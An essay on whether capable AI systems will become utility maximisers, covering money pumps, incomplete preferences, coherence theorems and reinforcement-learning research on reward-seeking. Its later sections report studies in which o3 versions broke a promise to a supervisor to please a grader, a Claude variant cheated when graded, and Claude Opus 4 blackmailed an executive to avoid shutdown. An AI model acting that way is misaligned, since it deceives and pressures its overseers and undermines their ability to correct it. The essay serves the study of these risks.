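Language models choose more consistently as they get larger, at least while the questions keep the same form. SJ Beard warns against extending this trend to conclude that a capable enough system will rank all possible outcomes and do whatever leads to the best one. In "Agency is not a natural kind", a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, Beard treats agency as a construct that helps us summarise messy facts about how people and programs make decisions. If we instead treat agents as a natural kind, with the utility maximiser as its perfect form, we will see every real system as an unfinished maximiser, and a forecast that AI will become one will be circular.

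A biologist can reasonably call a tadpole an unfinished frog because a known process turns tadpoles into frogs. Beard's worry therefore depends on whether any process turns capable AI systems into maximisers. The usual proposal is that the threat of exploitation does this.

### Paying to go in circles

The buyer in the earlier example takes the apple over the pear, the pear over the fig, and the fig over the apple. Suppose she has the apple, and a trader charges a penny for each swap. She pays to swap the apple for the fig, then the fig for the pear, then the pear for the apple. She now has the apple again but is 3p poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

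A money pump doesn't work on everyone with circular preferences. If the buyer knows which offers are coming, she can see that swapping the fig for the pear will lead her back to the apple she started with. She prefers the fig to the apple, so she stops after the first swap. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to catch people who look ahead, but a system that can recognise a pump has more than one way to avoid it. It could make its preferences consistent, or it could keep them and stop trading.

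### A ranking with gaps

Even if exploitation did eliminate circular preferences, the remaining preferences might be incomplete, and a utility function requires complete ones. In an example Beard borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone may prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and being a good lawyer to being a bad one, without having any preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer.

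We can add salaries to make the gap easier to see:

- A is a job as a writer for £40,000 a year.
- A-minus is the same job for £39,000.
- B is a job as a lawyer.

An agent may prefer A to A-minus, a worse version of A, but have no preference between B and either of them. She is not indifferent between A and B, because if she counted them as equal, she would have to prefer B to A-minus.

A trader might hope to exploit the gap in her preferences. She has A, and her preferences allow her to swap it for B, and then B for A-minus. She would end up with the job she started with, but earning £1,000 a year less.

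She can block this loss by never taking anything worse than an option she has already declined. When she gave up A for B, she declined A. A-minus is worse than A, so she refuses it and stays a lawyer. Beard suggests a stricter rule, under which she leaves her present career only for a better one, so she never leaves A for B. Her career then depends on where she started, but she doesn't have to remember what she has turned down, as the first rule requires. A program that starts every conversation with no memory of the last one could follow only Beard's rule.

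Neither rule supplies the missing preference. A person who follows the first rule might keep B when offered A, and on another occasion keep A-minus when offered B. If we read both choices as indifference, we have to conclude that she is indifferent between A and A-minus, even though she prefers A.

### What the theorems assume

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves that every agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some available alternative in at least one respect and better in none. The claim that such theorems exist is the first step in an argument about advanced AI systems. The remaining steps are that these systems will avoid dominated strategies, so they will be maximisers, and are then likely to resist people who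 try to shut them down or change their goals.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Their theorem, the most famous of those cited, doesn't imply that an agent who violates completeness will lose anything. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies. Roughly, a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But this theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't give an agent without them a reason to acquire them.

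A critic in the comments on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness "quite reasonable" and challenged him to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacked it and didn't seem dumb. Other readers described two such systems. One learns to imitate human values, including the gaps. The other works normally in familiar situations but leaves things alone in a situation unlike anything in its training. Suppose the second kind of system controls a reservoir and gets a bizarre reading. It leaves the gates as they are, whether open or closed, so it has no ranking of the two, and engineers might well pay extra for a system that behaves this way.

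A better reply to Thornley is that gaps can lead to worse outcomes even when nobody exploits them. Suppose an AI system manages a shop for Ann and Bob, and makes a change only if neither of them loses by it. Next month it will receive one of two equally likely offers. Under the first, Ann would gain 10 and Bob would lose 1. Under the second, Bob would gain 10 and Ann would lose 1. If the system waits until an offer arrives, it will reject it. But if it commits now to accepting whichever comes, Ann and Bob each have an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. By its own standard it should commit, and it will then behave as though it maximised the sum of their gains.

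This pushes systems towards completeness, and the pressure should grow as they get better at planning and making commitments. But it doesn't close every gap. If all the likely offers favoured Ann, Bob would gain nothing from the commitment, so the system would have no reason to make it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) defends a conclusion of similar strength, that coherence arguments describe a force acting on AI systems.

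### Everything maximises something

Beard argues that someone who follows a rule about declined jobs is a maximiser only in a nearly trivial sense, because we can write down a utility function that fits almost any behaviour. This is a reply to defenders of the original argument, who might count her as a maximiser because such a function fits what she does.

If we record everything a system does, then assign a utility of 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other, the system has maximised this function perfectly. The same is true of the fruit buyer who paid 3p to get her own apple back, because her function assigns a utility of 1 to the history in which she pays 3p and ends up with the apple. But we can't use that function to predict what she will do tomorrow.

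To get a prediction, we have to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend only on the fruit and money she ends up with, and more money is better, no utility function fits her three swaps. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a restriction of this kind, assuming that each action has exactly one result and that values concern only the state of the world at a final time.

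With that restriction, "this system is a maximiser" becomes a substantial claim, but it may be false of the systems people want. An assistant that refuses to lie, even when a lie would produce a better result, chooses partly by how a result comes about. We could include the lie in the description of the final state, but if we can include anything we like, the claim becomes trivial again. The threat of exploitation doesn't determine which features of a history should matter to a system.

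### Customers, designers and copies

AI systems might become maximisers because people want them to be. One reader of Beard's post argued that an AI system that could run a business or trade shares by itself would make a company a great deal of money, so somebody will build one whatever safety researchers think about the concept of agency. Beard discusses a related argument from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who points out that we want AI systems to achieve goals for us, and that stopping a system with bad goals is itself a goal.

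Beard accepts that these incentives exist but doubts that they determine the outcome. People usually direct one another with vague mission statements, social norms, and decision procedures with many checks and balances. Firms that compete in the market still depend on considerable unselfish cooperation among their staff.

Customers don't need an AI system to have a complete ranking of outcomes. A shop that buys pricing software needs it to rank prices by profit, not to compare a new opera house with a new hospital. Commercial pressure should therefore produce systems that choose very consistently among the options in their job. A system with a much broader job, such as running a whole company, would need a broader ranking, so the argument that commercial pressure will produce ideal economic agents is most convincing for systems like that.

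Competition can also favour behaviour that would be wrong for an economic agent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of copies, such as the running instances of one model family. The copies share a policy but may act differently, and in each generation they all face the same situation. Copies multiply if people reward their action and disappear if not.

Suppose each copy of an AI system must either send a document or withhold it. In each generation, people reward only one of these choices, sending 70% of the time and withholding 30% of the time. Each rewarded copy leaves two copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. A copy that cared only about its own survival should always send. If every copy does that, the lineage dies out the first time people reward withholding, so it has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten generations. If each copy instead sends with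 a probability of 70%, the lineage grows by about 9% per generation in the long run. At 90%, it shrinks by about 7%.

Selection therefore favours copies that choose at random in a particular proportion, which no ranking of the two actions can explain. If sending were better, a copy should always send, and if the two were equally good, sending 90% of the time would do as well as sending 70% of the time. Choosing in this proportion maximises the lineage's long-run growth, even though no individual copy is maximising anything.

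### Training a model to please its grader

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model could learn to do the tasks as its developers intended, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Its behavior would look the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

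Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they changed those beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which implied that its grader likes one style of code while its users like another, and trained a second copy on the reverse. The measure is

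grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

where the style is the one the first copy believes its grader likes. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explains why the users have to disagree with the grader. A model that learned only that its grader likes a style might adopt the style because it assumed users liked it too, or because it had read so much about it. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model may not believe the statement or may realise it is being tested.

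They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
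|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it learned anything new about the grader. The articles about a grader who values honesty changed its behaviour, so the result is as much about how easily it can be made to act honestly as about its dishonesty.

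This is better evidence of something like belief and desire than the experiments in which models ranked kayaks and human lives. When the researchers changed what the model believed about the effects of its actions, its actions changed as an agent's should under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

It is less clear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect.

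In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a theory of why some traits spread during training. They describe the pressures on a trait mathematically and test the description on several models and training methods. The theory predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

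Training on more varied tasks could favour thinking about the grader over tricks that help with only one kind of task. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice tasks. If they are split evenly into 10 kinds, a trick that helps with only one kind can be reinforced on 100 tasks. If they are split into 500 kinds, it can be reinforced on only two. Working out what the grader rewards could help with all 1,000 tasks in both cases. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same idea, this result requires that thinking about the grader improve scores on average and that the habit carry over from one kind of task to another at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* stresses that the model makes strong, unrealistic assumptions and needs testing.

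One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many environments but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training favours whatever carries over between environments, which may include good habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved models' behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

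### A ranking only where there is a grader

A model that seeks reward resembles the textbook agent within a single graded task. If it expects one answer to score 0.9, another 0.6 and a third 0.2, it has a complete and transitive ranking of the three. But the ranking covers only what the grader scores. Højmark and colleagues note that when there is no grader, the approval the model has been pursuing is undefined. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain range of situations, and say the model could rely on quite different habits in ordinary conversation.

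Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model's behaviour depended sharply on whether its response would be graded. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the tasks that most encouraged cheating, and it went on to cheat at other graded tasks. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, however, it refused, as the normal version did. The researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases by saying that they would grade the response and making a grader clearly visible. A single ranking of outcomes, with helping terrorists near the bottom, fits both the refusal and the misbehaviour only if the presence of a grader is part of the outcome.

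A model could in principle want as much reward as possible over its whole existence. It would then compare everything by its effect on that total, so its ranking would be complete. The o3 experiments don't test for this. To do so, researchers would have to find out whether a model would give up a high score now for several later, or would choose to move to an easier set of tasks. The experiments also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

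Training also doesn't have to produce anything as general as a goal. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" for anything that helps us predict a model's decisions, and gives the example that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one. Training could also favour broad motivations other than seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training.

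The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat in tests designed to tempt them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios, while Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and models from several other developers had rates in double figures. A low rate is reassuring about cheating but is weak evidence about reward-seeking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a model whose reasoning focuses on the grader will still behave well if it predicts that good behaviour will score well.

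### Goals without perfect consistency

Several readers told Beard that the post attacked the wrong target, because AI safety researchers can worry about goal-pursuing systems without assuming that those systems have complete preferences. An AI system that steadily works to prevent its own shutdown is dangerous even if it has no preference between poetry and law. One reader thought that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a fairly natural concept, and that the usual agent is a loose bundle of learned rules of thumb. A utility function meant to capture everything such an agent does would be extremely complicated and would still fail in places.

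*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) similarly treats agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and distinguishes different kinds and levels of agency. An agent at the highest level need not be a utility maximiser under this definition.

Goal-directed behaviour can also be crude. In a well-known experiment that Højmark and colleagues mention, a program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Because such agents often pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar environments, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 of these environments. To predict where the program in the coin experiment will run, we need to know its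 goal, but we don't need to assume that it ranks every possible outcome.

Beard largely accepts this reply but still objects that people often assume a system with goals will seek to become perfectly rational. The replies include no argument for this assumption, so Beard is right to ask for one each time someone makes it.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems whose learning is more like the brain's, told Liron Shapira in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"* that we should expect superintelligent AI to be ruthless, however friendly today's language models seem. If the next generation of systems learns mainly by pursuing results, evidence about models that learned mainly from human writing may not apply to it. But a system could pursue a result ruthlessly without having a complete ranking of outcomes, or vice versa.

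### Descriptions that end up in the training data

Beard also worries that describing AI systems as maximisers could make them more like maximisers. In a comment on the post, Beard says the physicist Leo Szilard supposedly advised workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice was useful because it made people careful, and it had no effect on the uranium. But describing an AI system can affect the system, because developers train language models on text that includes writing about AI.

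There is some evidence of this effect. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios. Anthropic first suspected that the model's later training was the cause, but now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

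Stories about evil computers don't describe utility maximisers, though, and many of the villains are inconsistent. Anthropic says that it has eliminated the behaviour from newer models, and that teaching Claude why such conduct is wrong worked best. So descriptions in the training data seem able to influence a model, but developers can counteract that influence.

The influence could still be hard to reverse if nobody looks for it. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a model has picked up from text. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process, in which the tendencies a model starts with affect what training strengthens. A model that starts by playing a single-minded maximiser might therefore end up closer to being one. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral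 Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

The prediction that advanced AI systems will become maximisers may affect those systems mainly through their developers. Borrowers who learn their credit ratings can change how they behave, but developers can redesign the system the prediction is about. An engineer who believes that every advanced system must become a maximiser may see no point in building one that leaves things alone in unfamiliar situations, and may train away gaps in its preferences that would have made it easier to control. The same belief has also led many people to work on safeguards, so it would be rash to stop discussing maximisers for fear of creating them.

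Researchers could test the direct effect with Højmark and colleagues' method. They could train one copy of a model on documents that describe AI systems as maximisers with a complete ranking of outcomes, and another on documents that describe them as having many limited aims, with no ranking between some of them. They could then offer each copy the options A, B and A-minus, and allow it to decline.
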